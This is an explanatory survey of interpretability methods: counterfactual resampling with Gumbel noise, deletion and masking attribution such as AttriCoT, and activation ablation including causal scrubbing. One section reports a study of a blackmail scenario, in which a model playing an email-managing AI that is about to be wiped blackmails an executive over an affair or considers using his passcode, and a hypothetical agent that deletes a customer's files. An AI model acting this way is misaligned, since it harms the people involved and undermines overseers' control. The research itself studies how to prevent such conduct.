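1. Run the original model over the text and record the score of every possible token at each position.
2. For the token that appears there, draw a winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, keeping only values below the winning total.
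4. Subtract the scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.
5. Generate a new text from the changed model or prompt, adding the same noise at each position. If the new text is longer than the original, draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text. Repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts, as in the example, where B survives only half the time.

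Inferring the noise makes most sense for text that the model itself wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) applied this method to school and university students' writing to generate improved versions that stay close to the originals. The model gave the students' writing a low probability, so the inferred noise mostly made up for the mismatch between the model and the students. The noise carried over more of the original once the researchers had trained the model on student writing. Even then, they describe the results as counterfactuals about a stand-in model, not about how the students wrote.

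An agent's results also depend on chance events outside the model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied a language model that configures a simulated 5G base station. They knew the model's noise but had to infer the noise in the network from its measured performance. Their predictions of what would have happened under a different instruction had a mean error of 0.15 for data throughput, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system afresh. They could check the predictions by rerunning the simulated network with the same random seed, which is impossible with a real network.

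### What replayed noise reveals

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few tokens. With the original noise, it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island, but then she wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the noise was the same, the new ending must come from the change of name. This doesn't show that the model associates "Maeve" with happy endings, because once one token differs, all later scores can shift. Each noise value is also tied to a token position, so if the new text gains or loses a word, noise that helped select a noun may now help select a verb.

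Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of changes to a model. They used MEMIT, which edits facts stored in the weights, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's activations towards some behaviour, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For each change, they had the original model continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then replayed the same noise through the changed model. Replaying it through the original model would reproduce every sentence exactly, so any difference was due to the change.

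Most of these sentences were unrelated to the purpose of the change, yet many came out differently. MEMIT was the most precise technique, with an edit distance (the share of the text that differs) of about 10–15%. After instruction tuning, one man's invented career changed from being a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission to being a politician. Edit distance doesn't distinguish a new fact from a new phrasing, and it can exaggerate such effects because one early difference may alter everything after it.

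The Louvre edit also often failed to place the museum in Rome. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that originally placed it in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Some versions changed other details too, such as the museum's founding date.

### The choice of noise

A model's token probabilities don't determine a strict counterfactual. In the example with A and B, A's share has to rise by 20 points, so at least half of the runs that produced B must switch to A. But all of them could switch if a third of the runs that produced A switched to B. The probabilities are therefore consistent with any chance between 50% and 100% that a run that produced B would have produced A instead. Gumbel-max gives 50%, which changes the fewest runs.

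Oberst and Sontag give an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A common kind of sampler lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random point falls. The order of the outcomes is arbitrary, but if outcome 2 occurred, the order determines what would have occurred under the intervention with the same random point.

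| Sampler | What outcome 2 would have been |
|---|---|
| Line, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Outcome 3 |
| Line, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Outcome 4 |
| Gumbel-max | Outcome 2 in about 77% of cases, otherwise outcome 4 |

All three samplers produce the same percentages on fresh draws, so drawing more samples can't reveal which one gives the right counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag object to the first sampler because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own. Gumbel-max sampling meets this condition, but so do some other samplers. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the choice of Gumbel-max by proving that if a sampler adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores and takes the maximum, only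 Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities for more than two tokens. Their defence still assumes that the sampler works this way.

The problem is milder for language models than in medicine because the sampler is a program that someone chose. If a run used Gumbel-max sampling and stored its noise, replaying that noise after a change shows exactly what the program would have written. The result depends on both the model and the sampler, so the same model with another sampler might have written something else. In tests by Chatzi and colleagues, counterfactual texts from a line sampler were less similar to the originals than those from Gumbel-max sampling, but more similar than fresh draws.

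*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative to keeping the noise fixed, in which the causal rules stay intact and the chance events differ.

### Tokens and meanings

Replaying the noise makes the original token more likely than a fresh draw would, even where that token now means something else. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In an alternative scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is now to confront it. Replaying the noise favours option 2 again, so the agent that cautiously hid from the bear is now likely to take the reckless option. The same would happen in a multiple-choice test if someone shuffled the answers.

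One remedy is to use a feature of the action's meaning, such as caution, instead of the token. The method infers the noise behind the observed feature, uses it to predict the feature in the new situation, and then weights the actions the model might take there by how well they fit the prediction. This requires only samples from the model, not the scores needed to infer token noise.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, which they steered from male towards female subjects. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they replayed token noise. But the method is designed to preserve whichever feature the researcher selects, so this result doesn't show that the professions would really have stayed the same. If the model associates women with different jobs, a change of profession is a genuine effect of the steering, and a method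 that holds professions steady will hide it. The choice of feature therefore depends on what the researcher wants to find out, and sampling can't settle either that choice or the choice of noise.

### Sharing noise to save samples

Shared noise also helps when a researcher only wants to estimate an average effect. In the example with A and B, the difference between a run with the intervention and an independent run without it has a variance of $0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2=0.40$. If each pair of runs shares its noise, the variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so the researcher needs 60% fewer pairs for the same precision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares models using shared noise and reports reaching the same conclusions on benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples.

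A researcher could likewise pair the rollouts drawn with and without a sentence. The saving would probably be smaller for long chains of thought, because the paired texts soon diverge and the shared noise then affects unrelated word choices.

### When each answer is useful

Fresh draws are the right choice for predicting a model's behaviour, such as which kinds of reasoning steps usually change its answers or whether a new instruction would make it safer. Future runs will have new random draws, so those of a past run are irrelevant. Results from fresh draws also don't depend on an assumption about noise. Strict counterfactuals are useful for examining one past output, such as a sentence that an edit to the model may have altered. They also suit a user who wants to change one word of a response and keep the rest as similar as possible.

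Questions of blame are also about past events. Pearl cites the civil-law test of whether an injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided but for the defendant's action. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in 40% of runs with a certain instruction and in 20% without it, and that it deleted them in one run with the instruction. Fresh runs without the instruction leave the files intact 80% of the time, but this is the probability that the instruction was to blame only if the random events in the original run would have had no effect on the outcome without it. Replaying the original run's Gumbel noise without the instruction gives a probability of 50%, which just fails the test because it requires more than 50%. The two deletion rates alone are consistent with any probability from 50% to 100%.

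## How do deleting, masking and rewriting text compare with resampling it?

Deleting or masking a sentence shows how much less likely the rest of a finished response becomes without it, while resampling shows what the model would have written instead and what would have followed. Writing a replacement by hand and letting the model continue is closer to resampling, but in some settings such text has little effect on what the model writes next. All these methods replace the text they remove with something, even if only a gap, and researchers had to choose what that should be long before models wrote out their reasoning.

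### What replaces a removed feature

Covert and colleagues compared explanation methods, many of which are for models that take a fixed list of input features, such as the entries on a loan application. These models can't run with an entry missing, so the methods remove a feature by replacing its value. The replacement can be a fixed baseline, such as zero or the feature's average. It can also be a marginal draw, which picks a value at random from the feature's own distribution and ignores the other features. A conditional draw picks only from values that occur together with the remaining features' values.

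Suppose the feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and the model outputs $x_1$. When both features are 1, the output is 1. The table shows the average output when a researcher keeps some of the features at 1 and replaces the rest.

| Replacement | Both replaced | Only $x_1$ kept | Only $x_2$ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal draw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
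| Conditional draw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The model never uses $x_2$. With conditional draws, however, keeping $x_2$ raises the output from 0.5 to 1, just as keeping $x_1$ does, because $x_1$ is always 1 when $x_2=1$. For the same reason, replacing $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output, so someone who removed one feature at a time would conclude that the only feature the model uses doesn't matter. Conditional draws show which features carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them.

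Marginal draws and fixed baselines correctly give $x_2$ no credit, but they create inputs that never occur, such as $x_1=0$ with $x_2=1$. A second model that outputs the product $x_1x_2$ agrees with the first model on every input that can occur. But replacing $x_2$ with a marginal draw lowers the second model's average output from 1 to 0.5, while the first model's stays at 1. The two models would get different explanations only because they behave differently on inputs that never occur. A fixed baseline is also arbitrary. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, replacing $x_1$ would have no effect.

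The same choices exist for text. Deleting a sentence is like replacing it with a fixed baseline, the empty string. Pasting in a sentence from another chain of thought is like a marginal draw, since the sentence is real but out of context. Resampling is a conditional draw that depends only on the text before the sentence. In the example, the conditional draw went wrong because it restored $x_1$ from $x_2$, which is a copy of $x_1$ and so an effect of it. This can't happen with resampling, because the later text is discarded and generated again. If one sentence states a result and the next repeats it, resampling the first can change both, while resampling the second usually reproduces the repetition.

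Deletion still has one advantage: a researcher can delete any sentence, including one for which resampling yields few alternatives.

### Deleting a sentence and rescoring the rest

The simplest deletion method, called leave-one-out, starts with a finished response and generates no new text:

1. Divide the prompt and response into units, such as sentences.
2. Run the model over the whole text and record the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
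3. Delete one unit, keep everything else and run the model again.
4. For each later unit, subtract the new log-probability from the original one.

A language model can score a whole text in one forward pass because it computes next-token probabilities at every position at once. Deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability of a later one if the deleted sentence made the later one more likely, and raises it if the deleted sentence made the later one less likely.

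Leave-one-out fails when two units contain the same information. Suppose a model reads two emails that both say a meeting is on Friday, and then writes "The meeting is on Friday." The log-probability of this response is −0.1 if at least one email is present and −3.1 if neither is. Deleting only one email leaves the log-probability at −0.1, so each email scores zero, even though the response depends on having one of them.

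Deleting units in different combinations reveals this dependence. ContextCite, a method from 2024, does so for the sources in a prompt, such as retrieved passages. As Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe it, the method fits a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts how the score of a response changes when sources are present or absent. If the surrogate is linear, each source has one weight, and the prediction is a constant plus the weights of the sources that are present:

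$$\text{score}\approx b+w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\dots$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights serve as the explanation.

In the email example, fitting this formula to the log-probabilities for all four combinations gives each email a weight of 1.5 and a constant of −2.35. The emails now share the credit equally, but the formula predicts the data badly. For one email it gives −0.85, when the true value is −0.1. For both it gives +0.65, which would be a probability above 100%. ContextCite avoids impossible values by using the logit of the probability, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can be any number. But the formula still can't represent that each email matters only when the other is missing.

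Rescoring keeps the later text, so it measures only direct effects, which can hide where a claim came from. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out in an earlier turn from the customer's health reason and an insurance record. A single attribution pass missed the health reason and gave its highest score to the turn just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

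To fix this, they repeat the attribution, going from the claim to the turns it drew on, then from those turns to their own sources. On a set of airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average for two attention-based scoring methods. Language models annotated which sources count as correct, so these figures measure agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from. Resampling measures the total effect, which includes these chains, without having to trace each link.

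### Masking a sentence

Instead of deleting a sentence, a researcher can leave it in the text and stop the model from reading it. An attention head gives each earlier token $j$ a weight $p_j$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of vectors $v_j$ that it computes from those tokens. Attention suppression sets the weights on a chosen sentence $M$ to zero and scales up the others so that they still add up to 1:

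$$\text{output}=\sum_{j\notin M}\frac{p_j}{1-\sum_{k\in M}p_k}\,v_j$$

Bogdan and colleagues suppressed attention to one sentence at a time, in every head of every layer. At each later token, they used KL divergence to compare the model's next-token distributions with and without suppression. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence, which gave a grid showing how strongly each sentence directly affects every sentence after it.

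In one response, the model converted the hexadecimal number 66666 to 419,430 in decimal while working out how many binary digits it has. The grid linked this result to a sentence 14 sentences later, where the model decided to check its calculations, and to one 27 sentences later, where it confirmed the result. Resampling is less suited to isolating such links because it measures total effects.

Suppression hides a passage and leaves every other token in place, while deletion joins the text on either side, which may not fit together. But models don't normally run with part of their own reasoning hidden. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression makes the model process off-distribution information, and that their score assumes this doesn't cause strange behaviour. The score also assumes that changes in token probabilities reflect changes in a sentence's meaning. Resampling needs neither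 assumption, so they used it to check the results.

### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended leave-one-out deletion to every pair of units in a response. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt into units $x_1,\dots,x_S$ and the output, including the final answer, into units $y_1,\dots,y_T$. It describes the log-probability of each output unit with a linear equation:

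$$\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s)+\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)+\gamma_t+u_t$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the researcher has deleted it. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $s$ on output unit $t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of the earlier output unit $\tau$. The constant $\gamma_t$ represents the log-probability of unit $t$ with nothing before it, and $u_t$ covers whatever the other terms leave out. AttriCoT deletes each unit in turn, rescores the remaining text in one forward pass and fits the coefficients by linear regression. It uses the average log-probability per token so that long units don't dominate.

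In the default version, the regression gives the same effects as plain leave-one-out. Exactly one run deletes unit $\tau$ on its own, and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, so the best value of $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the original score minus the score from that run. The equation then assumes that the effects would add up if several units were missing, but no run tests this. A second version also deletes random pairs of units, which doubles the number of runs but improved the test results below by at most about 1%. A linear equation can't represent overlap between two units, and the units in a random pair seldom overlap anyway.

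Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each output unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. A good ranking makes it fall quickly, so they scored each method by the area under the resulting curve. The main baseline was their adaptation of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method. The adaptation deletes sentences instead of suppressing attention, so it differs from AttriCoT mainly in scoring them by KL divergence. The table shows AttriCoT's gain over the stronger of two variants of this baseline.

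| Problems | Gain across the four models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects) | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −0.2% to 4% |

The test favours AttriCoT because both use the same kind of deletion and the same log-probability score. KL divergence doesn't distinguish deletions that raise the log-probability from those that lower it, so the baseline may give a high rank to a unit whose deletion raises it, which counts against the baseline here. The gains show that AttriCoT is better at predicting the effect of deletions on the existing text, but not that it is better at finding the steps that led to the answer.

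Two other approaches did much worse than AttriCoT on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues asked language models to rank the earlier units by importance, and the best of these rankings scored between 43% and 71% as high as AttriCoT. They also tried suppressing attention in only one layer and taking a shortcut to the output, which scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT. One likely reason is that, by that layer, the tokens after a suppressed unit already contain information from it.

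AttriCoT's coefficients also show that a step's influence on later steps falls sharply over the first few steps and then levels off. The prompt's influence is strong at the beginning of a response, weakens as the reasoning develops, and strengthens again about 50–80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that at this stage the models go back to the question to check an answer, but they haven't yet tested this.

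### One response or many

AttriCoT explains a single given response by showing which earlier units made its text likely. Wei and colleagues call this local attribution. Resampling explains a distribution of responses by showing how a sentence changes the outcomes the model tends to reach, so the two methods can disagree even when both work perfectly.

Suppose a model writes "Let n be the number of apples" and later "So n = 7." Deleting the first sentence makes the second much less likely, because nothing introduces the letter $n$, so AttriCoT would give the first sentence a high score. If the model instead resamples the first sentence, it may write "Let a be the number of apples" or use no letter at all, and still answer 7. In that case, the original sentence affected the wording of the response but not the answer.

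Deleting a sentence can also make it seem less important than it is. Suppose a model writes "I'll check the small cases first" and then works through them. The cases already worked make it obvious what comes next, so deleting the plan hardly changes the probability of anything after the first case. But without the plan, the model might have guessed a formula and got the wrong answer. Resampling would detect this because it generates the rest of the text again instead of keeping the worked cases.

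Finding out where a claim in a response came from needs an explanation based on deleting, masking or rewriting text. Resampling is more informative for finding out which steps make a model succeed or fail.

### How much the method of removal matters

Any score based on removing text depends partly on how the researcher removes it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured this dependence for explanations that pick out the most important words in an input. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. For each input, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens drawn from other inputs, leaving out words that would give away the label.

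They measured how much of the original prediction survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. The measurement was repeated with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the explanation. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

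In one example, a model classified "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. The explanation consisted of the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowered the score to 0.72, with a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them produced the input "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

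For explanations based on attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence. The largest gap was for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, replacement gave a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models, possibly because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

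Placeholder tokens, another common way of masking text, gave more extreme results. In a small test on GPT-2, the win rate of attention-based explanations was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either of two placeholders. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that placeholders make models like GPT-2 produce degenerate output, and they used only deletion and replacement in their main tests.

They present replacement as a way to keep the input within the normal range. It preserves the length and inserts tokens from real text, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Replacement draws from the marginal distribution, so it creates combinations that don't occur in practice, the weakness described earlier. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone, although both could fail in the same way.

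Comparing with random deletions also matters for chains of thought. Basu and Chakraborty tested the reasoning of ten large models on six tasks, using a standard deletion score and their own win rate against random deletions. The two measures often disagreed about whether the chosen text was necessary, and in 49 of the 53 disagreements it was necessary only by the standard score. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering commonsense questions, the standard score was 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%. Deleting almost any text did damage, so a high score didn't show that the chosen text mattered more than other text.

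The size of the removed unit can also change the result. Basu and Chakraborty tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 50 mathematics word problems. The win rate for necessity was 13% for tokens and 80% for whole steps, though they describe their results on reasoning steps as preliminary.

Resampling avoids the damage that gaps and random words cause, but its scores also need a comparison with chance. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same point rarely have identical outcomes. If there are two possible answers, the KL divergence between the sets averages about 0.01 nats, so a score of that size is not evidence of an effect.

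### Handwritten and transplanted sentences

A researcher can also insert a sentence with a chosen meaning, instead of removing text, and let the model continue from there. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy if not. They compared the two kinds of insertion in scenarios where a model might do something harmful. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays an AI system that manages a company's email. The system learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. Another scenario involves whistleblowing.

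The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from carrying out a threat. These expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, proposed alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They copied some from another model's chains of thought.
- They copied some from the same model's chains of thought, but from a different context.
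- They resampled the rest from the model at the point of insertion. They drew a batch of candidates and used sentence embeddings to select those with the intended meaning.

They inserted the sentences at the five points in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance. Off-policy sentences mostly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar at random points, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the most important points.

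Macar and colleagues also classified how the model responded immediately after each inserted sentence, using the 128 characters on either side. The model could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it without changing its plan, or change its plan.

| Reaction | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
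| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. Most of that difference came from the model acknowledging the resampled sentences without changing its plan. Resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than off-policy ones, so the model's immediate reaction can't explain the large difference in final outcomes.

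This may be partly because the changes of plan after off-policy sentences didn't last. In slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of such sentences to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where a model usually recovered from an inserted false claim if it could keep reasoning. A change of plan can also be in the wrong direction. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to drop the idea of using the executive's passcode and consider exposing his affair instead.

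Off-policy text can have weak effects, so a type of sentence may matter even if inserting a handwritten version changes nothing. Testing both on-policy and off-policy versions helps show whether unnatural wording is the reason. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on blackmail in either case, so unnatural wording is unlikely to explain that result.

### Is the comparison fair?

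Choosing resampled sentences by their meaning doesn't bias the measured effect of those sentences. A language model computes its next token from the text alone, so the distribution of continuations would be the same if a researcher typed in exactly the sentence that the model had sampled. Any difference in effect between handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore come from their meaning or wording.

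It therefore matters whether the sentences had the same meaning, and the examples suggest that they often didn't. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this," which could refer to almost anything. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," came straight after the model had suggested that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and it rejected that idea. The model then turned to writing to the board. Both sentences express doubt and may have similar embeddings, but only the second gives a reason to abandon a specific plan. Some of the advantage of resampled sentences may come from their relevance rather than their likelihood under the model.

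Another test by Macar and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave an AI agent access to the model's log-probabilities so that it could write sentences using wording that was likely under the model. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of the individual tokens. But a sentence can be likely because it is bland, so the result also fits the view that the effect depends on specific content.

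Differences between insertion points could also distort the comparison. A handwritten doubt can be inserted anywhere, but resampling produces one only where the model has some chance of expressing doubt. If the averages for resampled sentences include more points like these, they will overstate the advantage of on-policy text, because the model was already close to changing its output there. A stricter test would take each resampled sentence, write several paraphrases that are equally specific but unlikely under the model, and insert all of them at the same point.

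The right comparison also depends on the purpose. Resampled sentences are the right ones to test when studying how a model's own doubts affect its decisions, because the relevance of those doubts is part of what makes them effective. A developer who plans to insert a standard warning into a model's reasoning needs to know how well that exact warning works, even though it is off-policy.

The advantage of resampled sentences doesn't hold in every domain. When Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 22.5–24.2% for transplanted ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often than resampled ones, in 64.7% of cases against 55.1%. But on a separate scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had the largest average immediate effect, at 3.84 against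 3.49–3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a generic prompt to check the work makes sense almost anywhere. A model solving a mathematics problem may also routinely express doubt and then carry on.

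## What should stand in for an activation that is ablated?

When researchers ablate part of a model, they have to replace the activation they remove, because later layers need a vector as input. The five common replacements each remove different information, and some also cause damage unrelated to the lost information.

### Five replacements

Write $a(x)$ for the activation that a component, such as an attention head, produces on input $x$. The table shows what takes its place.

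| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | All information about the input, and the component's usual level | Nothing |
| Noise | $a(x)$ plus random numbers | Some information, depending on the size of the noise | The rest of the information |
| Mean | The average of $a$ over a set of inputs | All information about the input, and all variation | The usual level |
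| Resample | $a(x')$ for another input $x'$ | Whatever differs between $x$ and $x'$ | The usual level and the usual variation |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals | All information about the input, and all variation | Whichever fixed value suits the rest of the model best |

A component's usual activation level matters because the model can need the component even when its output carries no information about the input. If a head outputs the same vector on every input, mean and resample ablation change nothing, but zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may rely on.

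In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are total, and so is resample ablation when $x'$ is drawn at random. Adding noise is only partial, because the result still contains the original activation. In one of their tests, GPT-2-XL completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. This fell to 12.3% when they added noise with three times the natural spread to the vectors for the subject's name, and to 8.7% when they replaced those vectors with a constant. The noise had therefore probably left some information in place.

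Resample ablation is also partial if the researcher picks an $x'$ that resembles $x$. In the indirect object identification task, each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with words like "Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Replacing activations with ones from the same sentence with different names removes the identity of the names but keeps the sentence structure. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. The test is precise, but researchers have to devise suitable pairs of prompts for every task.

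Mean and resample ablation also depend on the set of inputs from which the replacement activation is taken. If those inputs all belong to the same task, an activation that carries information about the task to later layers hardly changes when it is replaced, so the ablation won't reveal its importance.

### When the mean and a random draw disagree

Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares the value, so the result is always 1. The component's mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the result to 0 and makes the component look important. Resample ablation inserts either +1 or −1, so the result stays at 1 and the component looks irrelevant. Mean ablation correctly shows that the result depends on the size of the output, while resample ablation correctly shows that it doesn't depend on the sign, which is the only part of the output that varies with the input.

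Lawrence Chan and colleagues argued for resample ablation in *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022. They reasoned that people who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to the task. Replacing that output with the component's output on a randomly chosen input tests this claim directly, because it preserves everything about the component's normal behaviour except its connection to the current input. One could test the stronger claim that later layers ignore the output completely by inserting enormous numbers, but this would wreck almost any model.

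Zero and mean ablation can also help or harm a model for accidental reasons. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one component is set to its mean, a value the component never takes naturally. Mean ablation then makes predictions worse on inputs where they are normally too high and better on inputs where they are too low. The component therefore looks useful on the first set of inputs and harmful on the second, even though it may carry no relevant information on either.

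### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, which uses resample ablation to test a whole hypothesis about how a model works. The hypothesis specifies which components matter for a behaviour and which feature of the input each one represents. If it is true, some activations can change without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing resamples all of these in the same run and measures how well the model still performs.

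Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines their results, and component C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

1. For D, pick another input with the same combined result, such as (8, 0, 4), where at least one of the first two numbers is also greater than 3.
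2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2). Give A the 9, but take the second and third numbers from a random input, since A supposedly ignores them.
3. For B, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second number, such as (2, 1, 6). Give B the 1 and take the other numbers from a random input.
4. For C, use its activation on a random input.
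5. Run D on these activations and compare the model's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements shouldn't lower the model's average performance over many inputs. The researchers report the percentage of performance recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss (its average error) and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

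One test used a small model that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about which heads mattered and how some of them worked recovered 84% or 88%, depending on which heads it described in detail. A more specific hypothesis that described all of those heads in detail recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, and testing this one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

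A popular account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, did worse under this method. In a two-layer language model, the simple version of the account recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers added several more ways for information to reach the heads, such as comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one.

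A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct. Some components suppress a rule of thumb on inputs where it would give wrong answers, but only reduce performance on inputs where it works. Leaving them out of a hypothesis can therefore raise performance on those inputs and hide the hypothesis's other errors. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

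Low scores have had more influence on the researchers. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a comment on the post that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these led the group to abandon such work a few months later. But a low score can occur either because the hypothesis missed information that the model uses or because the inserted activations pushed the model toward wrong outputs.

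### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training data.

Suppose a component outputs +3 or −3 equally often, and the model uses this number as the log-odds of answer A against answer B. Normally the model is about 95% sure of one answer. Mean ablation sets the number to 0, so the model gives each answer 50%, a KL divergence of 0.50 nats from its original output. Resample ablation inserts the original value half the time, which has no effect. The rest of the time it inserts the opposite value, which makes the model about 95% sure of the other answer, a divergence of 2.72 nats. The average divergence under resample ablation is therefore 1.36 nats, 0.86 more than under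 mean ablation. Both ablations remove all the information in the component, so the difference must come from spoofing.

Optimal ablation minimises this extra damage. It replaces the activation with the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. A computer finds $a^*$ by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step.

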